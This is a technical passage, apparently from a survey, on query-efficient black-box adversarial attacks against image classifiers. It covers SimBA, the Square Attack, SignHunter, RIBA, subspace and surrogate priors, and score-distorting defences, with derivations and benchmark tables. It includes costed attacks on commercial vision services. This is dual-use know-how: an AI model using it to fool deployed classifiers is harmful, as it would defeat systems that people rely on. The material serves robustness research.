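Chen and colleagues reached their figure by restricting the perturbation to a 32 by 32 pattern enlarged to fit the image, which left 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. They also attacked one especially difficult image, a bagel, and needed about 3.9 million queries before the network first classified it as a grand piano.

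Ilyas and colleagues call their method two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but caution that the two methods are not directly comparable. One attack searches for a small l2 perturbation and refines it until its iterations run out, while the other stops at its first success within an l-infinity limit. That limit, 0.05, is generous at this image size because it allows an l2 norm of almost 26. If r is 0.37, the white-box average for untargeted attacks, the linear formula gives only about 55 directions. Targeted failures are usually further away and the network is not linear, so a much higher measured count is unsurprising, though it is still only about 2 per cent of d.

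The lower count made attacks on paid services affordable. At the time, the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that rate, a median attack by Ilyas and colleagues would have cost less than $30, while estimating one full gradient by symmetric differences would have cost about $1,290. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some of its labels, and made it label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

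Later attacks reduced the number of queries in two ways. Some still estimated the gradient but chose better directions. The comparison *Back in Black* (2021) included one of these, the surrogate-guided method, among the recent state of the art. Other attacks, including the Square Attack used in AutoAttack, did not estimate gradients.

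## When does accept-or-reject random search do better?

Random search makes a random change to the current image, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss has risen. Rastrigin introduced the method in 1963. It needs more queries than a gradient estimate on the linear example, but often far fewer on real image networks, because an attacker can bias its proposals towards the kinds of change those networks are sensitive to.

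### One direction at a time

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, is one of the simplest versions. The searcher first fixes a step length ε and an orthonormal basis, which is a set of d directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random direction q that the search has not yet used.
2. Query the image with εq added. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
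3. Otherwise, query the image with εq subtracted, and keep that if the probability falls.
4. If neither sign helps, discard q.

Because the directions are perpendicular, no step cancels another, and T kept steps give a perturbation of length exactly ε√T.

To count the queries for the linear example, take a basis with a random orientation. The alignment of each direction with w is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so its average size is √(2/(πd)). SimBA always keeps the sign that helps, so T steps raise the loss by about Tε√(2/(πd)). Dividing this by the length ε√T gives the alignment of the whole perturbation,

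√(2T/(πd)).

Setting it equal to r/R gives

T = (π/2) · d(r/R)².

With d = 3,072 and R = 2r, SimBA needs 1,206 directions. The first sign it tries is right half the time, so each direction takes 1.5 queries on average, and the total is about 1,810. The measured average on real networks is 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction. A gradient estimate needed only 770 queries, because it moves furthest along the steepest directions. SimBA moves equally far along every direction, so it uses as many queries on directions that hardly matter as on the steepest ones.

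A longer step reduces the number of queries but produces a larger perturbation. Doubling the step length ε halves the number of directions needed to reach the boundary, but makes the final perturbation √2 times as long.

The simplest basis consists of single input values. With this basis and ε = 0.2, each step changes one colour value by 51 brightness levels. In this setup, SimBA fooled the ImageNet network ResNet-50 on 98.6 per cent of 1,000 images, with an average of 1,665 queries and a mean l2 norm of 3.98 for the perturbations. In the same test, the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 85.4 per cent of images, with an average of 28,174 queries and a mean norm of 8.27. That attack ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. SimBA also worked on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, where it removed the top three labels from about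 70 per cent of 50 images within 5,000 calls, which cost $7.50 at the time.

A basis of low-frequency patterns reduced the average number of queries on ResNet-50 to 1,283. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports that a basis learned from gradients also beat changing single input values, but did not generally beat the low-frequency patterns. Low-frequency patterns may perform nearly as well as any single fixed basis can.

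SimBA cannot reverse a bad step, because later directions are perpendicular to earlier ones. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA with an l2 limit of 5, its success rate stopped rising once the perturbations had reached that length. The attack in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints small visible strokes on an image. It avoids SimBA's problem by going back to earlier strokes and trying replacements.

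### The Square Attack step by step

The Square Attack uses the whole budget from the first query and can overwrite earlier changes. Under an l-infinity limit ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colour channels by +ε or −ε at random, and query the result.
2. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule. On a 224 by 224 image, the standard setting starts with 5 per cent of the pixels, which gives a side of 50. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps and four more times after that, ending with a side of 3.
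3. Place the square at random. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip each value to within ε of the original image, and then to the range 0 to 1.
5. Query the new image. Keep it if the loss is the highest so far, and otherwise discard it. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The changes are 2ε because a value at −ε has to move that far to reach +ε. If the value is already at +ε, adding 2ε overshoots and clipping returns it to +ε. Each proposal therefore sets a whole channel of the square to +ε or −ε. Every input value stays at one end of its allowed range, so the image stays at a corner of the allowed region.

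For a linear classifier, the best perturbation within an l-infinity ball is the sign step, which also ends at a corner. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful perturbations of deep networks usually lie at corners too, so a search loses little by ignoring the interior.

### Why squares?

Changing a square alters the loss by roughly the sum of the gradient entries inside it, each multiplied by the change to that value. Suppose the h² gradient entries in one colour channel of a square with side h are all equal. If every pixel changes by the same amount, all h² contributions add up. If each pixel's change has an independent random sign, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is about h times a single pixel's contribution. For a square of side 50, the multiples are 2,500 and about 50. Real gradients are less uniform, but they often vary little between neighbouring pixels.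 In the linear example with random weights, neighbouring values are unrelated, so squares would give no advantage.

One reason to prefer squares to other shapes is that the first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters to square patches of the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. For 3 by 3 filters and 36 changed pixels, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2 by 18 strip covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square, or the nearest shape to one, covers the most patches for a given area. This argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer, so it explains the choice of squares but doesn't prove that the attack is the fastest.

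### Results on ImageNet

The table shows untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The means and medians cover only successful attacks. Bandits estimates gradients, reusing information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. The evolution strategy adjusts the colours of a fixed set of tiles, and SignHunter and the Parsimonious attack search over signs.

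| Attack | Inception v3: failures | Mean (median) queries | ResNet-50: failures | Mean (median) queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 (218) | 1.4% | 727 (136) |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 (237) | not reported | not reported |
| Evolution strategy on tiles | 2.3% | 424 (20) | 1.2% | 417 (20) |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 (95) | 0.1% | 129 (39) |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 (24) | 0.0% | 73 (11) |

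The Square Attack had the fewest failures and the lowest mean number of queries on both networks. It also did best in targeted attacks on Inception v3, where it averaged 4,584 queries with no failures, while the best version of the evolution strategy averaged 6,662. However, the Square Attack's l2 version failed on 33.5 per cent of targeted attacks on that network, compared with about 25 per cent for both Bandits and the low-frequency version of SimBA.

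A limit of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, which produces visible changes. With a limit of 4 levels, the Square Attack's mean on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652 queries, or about ninefold. In the linear example, the number of directions is proportional to 1/R², which predicts a tenfold rise. The close match is partly luck, because the mean rose about fivefold on Inception v3 and about fourteenfold on VGG-16-BN.

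Andriushchenko and colleagues also changed one part of the attack at a time on ResNet-50, with the original limit of 0.05. Every version fooled the network on all the images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed in each proposal | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
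| Square | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels lowers the mean the most, from 339 to 73. Using one sign for each channel of the square roughly halves the mean, from 153 to 73. The striped start lowers the mean only from 91 to 73 but more than halves the median, so it mainly helps on easy images. Even the version with scattered pixels and independent signs had a lower mean than Bandits, which suggests that staying at the corners is itself useful.

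The effect of the shrinking schedule is less clear. The mean stayed below 140 queries when the square initially covered anywhere from 1.25 to 40 per cent of the pixels, so the initial size is not critical. But none of these tests compared a shrinking square with one of constant size.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this type of random search brings the gradient close to zero, at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires proposals to have, on average, some minimum alignment with every possible gradient. The l-infinity Square Attack does not meet this condition. If the gradient's signs alternate like the colours of a chessboard, the contributions inside any 2 by 2 square cancel, so a constant change to that square has no first-order effect.

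The condition does hold when each pixel gets its own sign, but that version needs twice as many queries on ResNet-50. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation. Even then, it guarantees only a point where the gradient vanishes, and the model may not fail there. The case for the Square Attack therefore rests on its measured performance.

### Networks with misleading gradients

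Random search needs only a comparison between two losses, so it can make progress where the gradient is useless. One example is an MNIST network trained against l-infinity perturbations and attacked with an l2 limit of 2.0, a combination known to mask gradients. PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy only to 59.8 per cent, while a single run of the Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced it to 16.7 per cent.

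Three other attacks that avoid backpropagation still left accuracy high: SimBA at 87.6 per cent, Bandits at 80.1 and SignHunter at 95.9. The Square Attack's longer steps probably help it cross regions where small changes have no effect. SignHunter was limited for a different reason, because its l2 version tries only perturbations that change every input value by the same amount.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a defence that averages a network's output over random points near the image. Under PGD it seemed to keep 76.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, but the Square Attack reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

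### Searching over signs

Since the best l-infinity perturbations are usually at corners of the l-infinity ball, a search can just choose a plus or minus sign for each input value. The Parsimonious attack divides the image into a coarse grid, chooses a sign for each cell by local search, then splits the cells into smaller ones and repeats. Unlike the Square Attack, it can only change squares that lie on the grid.

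SignHunter, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, flips signs in a fixed order. It starts with a guess for all the signs, flips them all, and keeps the flip if the loss rises. It then does the same for each half of the input values, each quarter, and so on down to single values. If the loss is close to linear, the completed search is at least as effective as FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. For d = 3,072, the full search takes about 8,190 queries, more than the 3,073 needed to recover all the signs by flipping the values one by one. However, starting with large blocks may produce a useful perturbation long before the search is complete.

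In the linear example, this advantage disappears if all the weights have the same magnitude and random signs. SignHunter then reaches the alignment of one half needed at R = 2r when it has gone through blocks of three values, because the best common sign for three random weights captures, on average, half of what separate signs would. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 queries. SimBA has to change 768 values, one at a time, which takes about 1,150 queries. The large blocks are worth testing only if neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign.

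In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) replace the squares with superpixels, compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Their attack starts with +ε everywhere and flips one colour channel of one superpixel at a time, keeping any flip that does not lower the loss. When it has tried every superpixel, it divides the image into about four times as many. They compared the attacks on 19 ImageNet networks with an l-infinity limit of 4 brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified after the attack, including those the network got wrong from the start.

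| Network and number of steps | Parsimonious | SignHunter | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, 100 | 33.9 | 50.1 | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, 1,000 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| Robust ResNet-50, 100 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 44.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50, 1,000 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 50.2 |

Of the three older attacks, SignHunter did best on all 19 networks after 100 steps but usually worst after 1,000. By then the Parsimonious attack had a small lead on most of the robust networks, while the Square Attack led clearly on the ordinary one. The Superpixel Attack beat the best older attack by an average of 1.65 percentage points after 100 steps and 2.10 after 1,000. Following the colours of the image therefore seems to help a little.

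### Learning from earlier queries

An accept-or-reject search keeps only its best image so far, whereas Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to every loss it has measured and queries the most promising point under that model. This takes more computation per query, and the model is hard to fit when there are many variables. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Bayesian attacks as competitive only when very few queries are available. Even below 200 queries, they found that the Square Attack's success rate was about 20 per cent higher than a Bayesian attack's on each of three networks. They took the Bayesian results from that attack's paper, which used a different sample of images.

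RIBA, a newer attack from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), also learns from its past queries. It keeps a normal distribution over perturbations and trains a very small network to predict how close each perturbation brings the target model to failing. After every query, it updates this network 40 times and adjusts the distribution 120 times, shifting it towards perturbations with high predicted values. None of these updates requires another query.

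| Network | SimBA, mean (median) queries | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 233 (116) | 147 (67) | 107 (50) |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1,567 (1,021) | 221 (31) | 239 (66) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,154 (690) | 204 (102) | 311 (79) |

RIBA and the Square Attack each succeeded on at least 99 per cent of images, while SimBA failed on 15 to 20 per cent of the ImageNet images. RIBA was clearly better only on CIFAR-10, where Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on the same network. The Square Attack's median was three times as high on ViT-B/16 as on Inception v3. ViT-B/16 is a transformer and does not rely on convolutional filters, so this result fits the idea that the attack's stripes suit convolutional networks.

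RIBA can also send several perturbations at once. With batches of eight, its attack on the CIFAR-10 network took 24 rounds of queries instead of 107, although the total number of queries rose to about 190. The Square Attack needs the result of each query before it can propose the next, so it can be slower against a service that accepts batches.

### When the returned scores are distorted

A defender can disrupt these searches by slightly changing the returned scores without changing the predicted class. In the linear example, a typical SimBA step changes the loss by only about a thousandth of r, so a small distortion can make a bad step look good.

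Suppose that a fraction e of the steps go the wrong way, however steep the slope. The wrong steps cancel some of the right ones, so progress shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e while the perturbation stays just as long. The number of directions needed grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 2e)².

If 10 per cent of steps are wrong, SimBA needs about 1,885 directions instead of 1,206. If 25 per cent are wrong, it would need about 4,800, but the basis contains only 3,072, so the attack cannot reach the boundary within R = 2r.

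Many defences create such errors by adding random noise to the input or the scores. A searcher can repeat each query and average the answers, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of repeats. If the noise is ten times as large as the change in loss, about a hundred repeats will make the two equal. These defences greatly increase the number of queries a search needs, but they don't remove the information it uses.

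Averaging does not help against a fixed distortion, because the altered scores are the same every time. Javeri and colleagues' defence uses such a distortion to make estimated gradients point the wrong way. It also tends to make random search keep changes that hurt the attack and reject ones that help it. They report that it substantially lowers attack success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without reducing accuracy, and that it also works against attacks adapted to it.

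The theoretical argument about gradient-estimating attacks is less conclusive. It is a proof that the defence raises an upper limit on how much gradient remains after a given number of steps, but a higher limit does not prove that the attack is slower. If a defence reversed every comparison, a searcher who knew this could reverse the accept rule.

An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted class, which these defences leave unchanged. The defences therefore can't make an attack harder than a label-only attack already is. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, three label-only methods averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, or 18 to 74 times SimBA's average, and their perturbations were at least one and a half times as long as SimBA's.

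## Can the search be confined to fewer dimensions?

Estimating a gradient from output scores takes a number of queries proportional to d, so searching fewer dimensions can reduce the number of queries. The searcher chooses m directions and tries only combinations of them, which form an m-dimensional subspace. A smaller subspace has fewer slopes to measure, but it may leave out most of the gradient, in which case the search needs a larger perturbation.

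### Random subspaces

Suppose the searcher picks the subspace at random. In the linear example, the best perturbation points along the projection of w, the part of w that lies in the subspace. As with a gradient estimate from m perpendicular directions, its alignment with w is about √(m/d). The nearest failure in the subspace is therefore at a distance of about

√(d/m) · r.

Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose boundaries are flat enough. With m = 0.01d, the nearest failure is only ten times as far away as in the full space. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means searching about 31 dimensions out of 3,072.

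With m = 768 the distance is 2r, which is exactly the budget. It varies by about 2 per cent from one random subspace to the next, so roughly half of all 768-dimensional subspaces contain a failure within the budget. On a small CIFAR-10 network with m = d/4, the same ratio as here, the measured distance averaged 1.01 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With m = d/100 the standard deviation was 0.19, because chance has a larger effect when the random subspace is small.

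The theorem also holds for more sharply curved boundaries as m grows, because the search doesn't have to go as far. With a single random direction, a ball of radius 15,000r had to fit against the boundary on either side, but a radius of about 23r is enough when m = 768.

A subspace can be built from recognisable patterns. Fawzi and colleagues made one from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. It had about 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. Adding a faint combination of these words to the image changed a network's label to "pineapple", but the altered image looked the same as the original.

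### Why a random subspace saves no queries

The gradient estimate in the linear example also needed 768 perpendicular directions. The numbers match because measuring slopes along 768 random directions is the same as searching the random subspace they span.

Choosing a random subspace first and then measuring slopes inside it gains nothing. Let s be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. If the searcher measures n perpendicular directions, chosen at random within the subspace, they capture a share of about sn/m. The search succeeds when this share reaches (r/R)², which takes

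n = (m/s)(r/R)².

For a random subspace, s is about m/d, so m cancels and n is again d(r/R)². A subspace saves queries only if it contains more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension would. If s is less than (r/R)², the subspace contains no failure within the budget, so no number of queries will find one.

| Subspace in the linear example, R = 2r | Dimensions m | Share s | Directions needed |
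|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space | 3,072 | 1 | 768 |
| Random | 768 | 0.25 | 768 |
| Random | 192 | 0.06 | No failure within budget |
| Well chosen | 192 | 0.5 | 96 |
| Poorly chosen | 192 | 0.05 | No failure within budget |

### When the attacker controls only some inputs

Some attackers can't choose their subspace, such as those who control only one of the sensors in a system that combines several. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how this restriction affects the success of PGD. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, choosing a new random subspace for each image. Some subspaces allowed changes only to a random selection of input values, and others were spanned by random perpendicular directions.

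With a perturbation limit ε in the lp norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p is the index of the norm, not the failure rate. The exponent is ½ for the l2 norm, which agrees with the √(d/m) rule, and 1 for the l-infinity norm. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values therefore needs a change about three times as long in total under l2, and a limit on each value ten times as large under l-infinity.

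The exponents differ because when some values are blocked, an l2 attacker can change the others more within the same total limit, while an l-infinity attacker cannot, since each value has its own fixed limit. In the linear example with r = 1 and equal weights, moving all 3,072 values by 4.6 brightness levels reaches the boundary. With only 768 values available, each must move by 18.4 levels, which doubles the l2 length of the perturbation.

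An earlier experiment fits the l-infinity rule. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20 per cent of input values and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, this fooled an ImageNet network on more than 60 per cent of 1,000 images. The effects of the random signs mostly cancel, so the step has about the same effect as one with every sign correct and ε = 0.01.

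On ImageNet, PGD's success fell markedly only when the attack could change fewer than about 10 per cent of the values. This threshold is probably not general. An ordinary ResNet-50 fails under very small perturbations, so many of the tested budgets were larger than the attack needed. Against a more robust network, success would presumably start to fall at a higher percentage. The success rates also include images the network misclassified before any attack, about 27 per cent of the total.

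The rule works less well for the l1 norm. For a linear classifier, the best l1 perturbation puts all of the allowed change into the input value with the largest weight, so success depends on whether the attacker happens to control that value or one nearly as influential.

### How much of the gradient the subspace must contain

A useful subspace has to work for many images whose gradients point in different directions. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gradient's projection onto it has an alignment of at least α with the gradient. The probability is over the random choice of image and, if the subspace is also random, the choice of subspace.

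A random m-dimensional subspace meets the condition with

α = √(m/d) − t and δ = 2 exp(−t²d/2),

for any t between 0 and √(m/d). With d = 3,072, m = 768 and t = 0.05, the alignment is at least 0.45 with a probability of more than 95 per cent.

The searcher can do better by collecting gradients from many images and finding the few directions that account for most of their squared length. To do this, the searcher scales each gradient to length 1, computes the covariance matrix of the results, and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the k largest eigenvalues add up to s, these k directions contain at least a share s of the squared length on average. An image whose alignment with the subspace is below α has more than 1 − α² of its squared length outside, and the average outside is at most 1 − s. The fraction of such images is therefore at most

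(1 − s)/(1 − α²).

If 50 directions contain 90 per cent of the squared length, at least 86 per cent of images have an alignment of one half or more, which is enough for R = 2r in the linear example. A random 50-dimensional subspace typically has an alignment of only 0.13.

On a nonlinear network, overlap with the gradient at the image is not enough, because the gradient changes as the search moves away from the image. If the gradient's norm is at least β and the gradient changes by at most θ over the distance searched, the guaranteed overlap drops from α to α − θ/β. The subspace may also miss the failures. For example, if they fill a ball and the search follows a single line, the line can start in a promising direction and still miss the ball, however far it extends.

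Even so, a small random subspace can contain adversarial perturbations if they are allowed to be sizeable. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a linear classifier whose inputs have d standard normal entries and whose boundary passes through the origin. A random subspace of about √d dimensions contains perturbations of length d^(1/4) that change the label of about 68 per cent of inputs on one side of the boundary. For d = 3,072, that means 55 dimensions and a length of 7.4, compared with a typical input length of 55. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) draw a similar conclusion in the earlier preprint *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* for neural networks whose boundaries lie at a distance of order 1.

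In the experiments, which included a network that separates handwritten 0s from 8s, the success rates never fell below the predicted lower limits. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and moving along its eigenvector alone fooled the networks on many new images. However, gradients may be unusually similar when there are only two classes, and the theory does not yet cover more classes. Among fully trained networks, it covers only those whose weights have stayed close to their random starting values.

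### Counting the directions that lead to a failure

The number of perpendicular directions that lead to a failure depends strongly on the budget. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can have an alignment of α or more with the gradient, because their squared alignments add up to at most 1. In the linear example, this allows up to four perpendicular failures at R = 2r and up to a hundred at R = 10r. The directions can reach this maximum only if they are all equally aligned with the gradient. If one of them points straight along w, there can be no others.

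They used this construction on networks that classify MNIST digits, which have 784 input values, with perturbations of length up to 5.

| Networks | Perpendicular failures found | Failures that also fooled a second network | Random draws from their span that fooled the first network | Draws that fooled the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44 | 25 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15 | 2 | 80% | 63% |

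If these draws were uniform, a single flat boundary can't explain the high success rates, because a perturbation and its opposite can't both cross it. So the boundaries may partly surround the image within these subspaces. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues on CIFAR-10 networks also suggest this.

Tramèr and colleagues used the network's gradient to find the 44 failure directions. A black-box searcher sees only scores and lacks the gradient, so their result does not mean that 44 queries would be enough. That searcher needs a prior, meaning information about the gradient from a source other than new queries.

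### Low frequencies and tiles

One common prior is that gradients vary smoothly across an image. A cosine or Fourier transform expresses any perturbation as a sum of wave patterns, and the searcher keeps only those with long wavelengths. Keeping the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 192 dimensions. If these dimensions contain half of the gradient's squared length, the search needs 96 directions instead of 768.

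*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that restricting the search to low frequencies makes attacks on models with hidden internals substantially more efficient and is easy to add to existing methods. When SimBA attacked ResNet-50, using low-frequency patterns reduced the number of queries by 23 per cent. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses low-frequency subspaces in a search that relies only on the model's predicted labels.

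Searching only low frequencies fails if the network is insensitive to low-frequency changes. Suppose a defender trains the model in the linear example to resist such changes, and the low frequencies' share of the gradient's squared length falls from a half to a fifth. This is below the quarter needed at R = 2r, so the low frequencies no longer contain a failure within the budget. If r has not changed, a gradient estimate in the full space still succeeds with 768 directions. A low-frequency search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the searcher should add higher frequencies before giving up.

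Tiles use the same smoothness more directly. The searcher divides the image into squares of k by k pixels and changes every pixel in a square by the same amount, separately for each colour, which reduces the dimension by a factor of k². If two gradient entries in the same tile have an average correlation of ρ, the tiles contain a share

s = (1 + (k² − 1)ρ)/k²

of the squared length. The ratio m/s, which takes the place of d in the query count, is then

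d / (1 + (k² − 1)ρ).

This has the same form as the formula for correlated trials in a cluster. With 4 by 4 tiles and a correlation of 0.5, m/s is about 361, so the linear example needs about 90 directions. If the weights are unrelated, ρ is zero and the tiles do not reduce the number of directions needed. Worse, at R = 2r, the tiles' share of one sixteenth is too small for them to produce any failure within the budget.

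Loss gradients don't seem to have only a few large entries, according to Ilyas and colleagues. If they did, a searcher could use compressed sensing to recover them from far fewer than d measurements, without choosing a subspace or knowing in advance where the large entries are.

### Reusing the previous gradient

An attack that takes many short steps can also reuse its earlier gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients along the path of the NES attack, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Their Bandits attack therefore carries its estimate from step to step and uses new queries to correct it.

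Suppose each step measures n new directions. If the change in the gradient is unrelated to the errors in the old estimate, the estimate keeps about 0.9², or 81 per cent, of its squared alignment after each step, and the new measurements add about n/d. The squared alignment then settles at about 5.3n/d, roughly what measuring five times as many directions per step would give without the old estimate.

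The saving in queries may be much smaller, because an ordinary attack already adds up its earlier estimates in the perturbation. On a linear model, reuse cannot beat the limit of d(r/R)² directions. Reuse helps most when the gradient changes enough to make old steps outdated but not enough to make the old estimate useless. If the cosine were 0.5, reuse would be equivalent to sampling just a third more directions per step.

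The table shows results on the ImageNet network Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The query columns include only images on which NES fooled the network.

| Attack | l-infinity: failures | l-infinity: mean queries | l2: failures | l2: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, previous gradients | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits, previous gradients and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

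Reusing previous gradients cut the mean number of queries by 30 per cent under the l-infinity limit and 18 per cent under the l2 limit. Adding tiles cut it by a further 42 per cent under l-infinity and 59 per cent under l2.

### Gradients from a surrogate model

A surrogate model gives a specific guess for each image. The searcher computes the surrogate's gradient by backpropagation and tries that direction on the target. If its alignment a with the target's gradient is above r/R, the first query succeeds in the linear example. Otherwise, the searcher can combine it with random directions, which have to supply the remaining alignment:

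n = d · ((r/R)² − a²)/(1 − a²).

| Surrogate's alignment | Extra random directions, R = 2r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 768 |
| 0.1 | 745 |
| 0.3 | 540 |
| 0.4 | 329 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 |

An alignment of 0.1 reduces the number of queries by only 3 per cent, even though it is more than five times that of a typical random direction. At R = 10r, any surrogate with an alignment slightly above 0.1 succeeds immediately. Surrogates are therefore most useful when the budget is large or the two models are very similar.

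*Subspace Attack* (2019) confines the search to the span of gradients from several reference models. It randomly drops parts of these models to make their gradients more varied. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack beat earlier methods by large margins, even when the reference models were trained on a small data set that shared no images with the target model's training data.

Confining the search entirely to directions taken from reference models is risky, because all the models may miss the same part of the target's gradient. It is safer to draw random directions from the whole space and favour those near the surrogate's gradient, as the attack with a transfer-based prior does. With a poor surrogate, the search is then slower but can still succeed.

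Surrogates often work because different models have similar boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundary of an ordinary MNIST network was 1.64 from an image, on average, in an adversarial direction. Along the same direction, the boundary of another ordinary network was 0.32 away from the first network's boundary, and that of an adversarially trained network was 0.63 away. A perturbation of length 5 was usually enough to cross both boundaries.

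An adversarial example that fools one model does not always fool another. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a version of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models. In their tests of convolutional networks, only 2 of the 15 perpendicular failures transferred, so counting the failures on one model can overestimate the number of ways to attack another.

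### What the surrogate costs

Query counts omit the computation used for training, which can be large. For example, Godfrey and colleagues trained their ResNet9 for 160 passes through the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. That took 8 million forward and backward passes, which require roughly as much computation as 16 to 24 million forward passes. If a surrogate of this size saved all 768 queries per image against an equally large target, the searcher would have to attack between 21,000 and 31,000 images to save as much computation as the training used, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

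A searcher who downloads a suitable network does not have to train one. If the searcher trains a network on images labelled by querying the target, those queries count toward the total. For example, labelling 50,000 images and then attacking 100 adds 500 queries per attack.

### Learned priors in recent attacks

Several newer attacks use machine learning to choose the search space. AdvFlow searches the inputs of a pre-trained generative model instead of individual pixels. DifAttack trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) on pairs of clean and adversarial images, then varies only the features linked to the attack. CGAttack learns a distribution of adversarial perturbations from surrogate models and adjusts part of it to the target. MCGAttack trains a similar generator across many surrogate tasks so it can adapt after only a few queries.

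*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared these methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with at most 100 queries each. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| DifAttack | 46.7 | 17.2 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| CGAttack | 44.0 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
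| MCGAttack | 82.6 | 49.4 | 23.8 | 26.6 |

When MCGAttack succeeded against ResNet-50, it needed only 4.2 queries on average, which suggests that its generator had learned most of the attack before the first query. Against Swin, a transformer, it succeeded less than a third as often and needed 31 queries when it did. The learned directions may suit convolutional networks better, although ConvNeXt is also convolutional and was much harder to fool than ResNet-50.

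Song and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own attack, ASA, which searches over written instructions for editing a photograph. A language model proposes changes to the background, weather or materials, and an image generator makes them. The target network's scores then guide the next proposals. ASA had the highest success rate on all eight networks, but Song and colleagues may have tuned the competing methods less carefully than their own.

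ASA does not limit the size of the perturbation, so its results are not directly comparable with those of attacks that must stay within a budget R. It needs no training for the attack itself, but it relies on two large pre-trained models and runs the image generator for every candidate. Each query therefore takes far more computation than one evaluation of the target.

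## How are directions chosen when only the label is visible?

In the linear example, the label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than r and for almost every random perturbation of length 2r, so a label-only searcher learns almost nothing from queries near the original image. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

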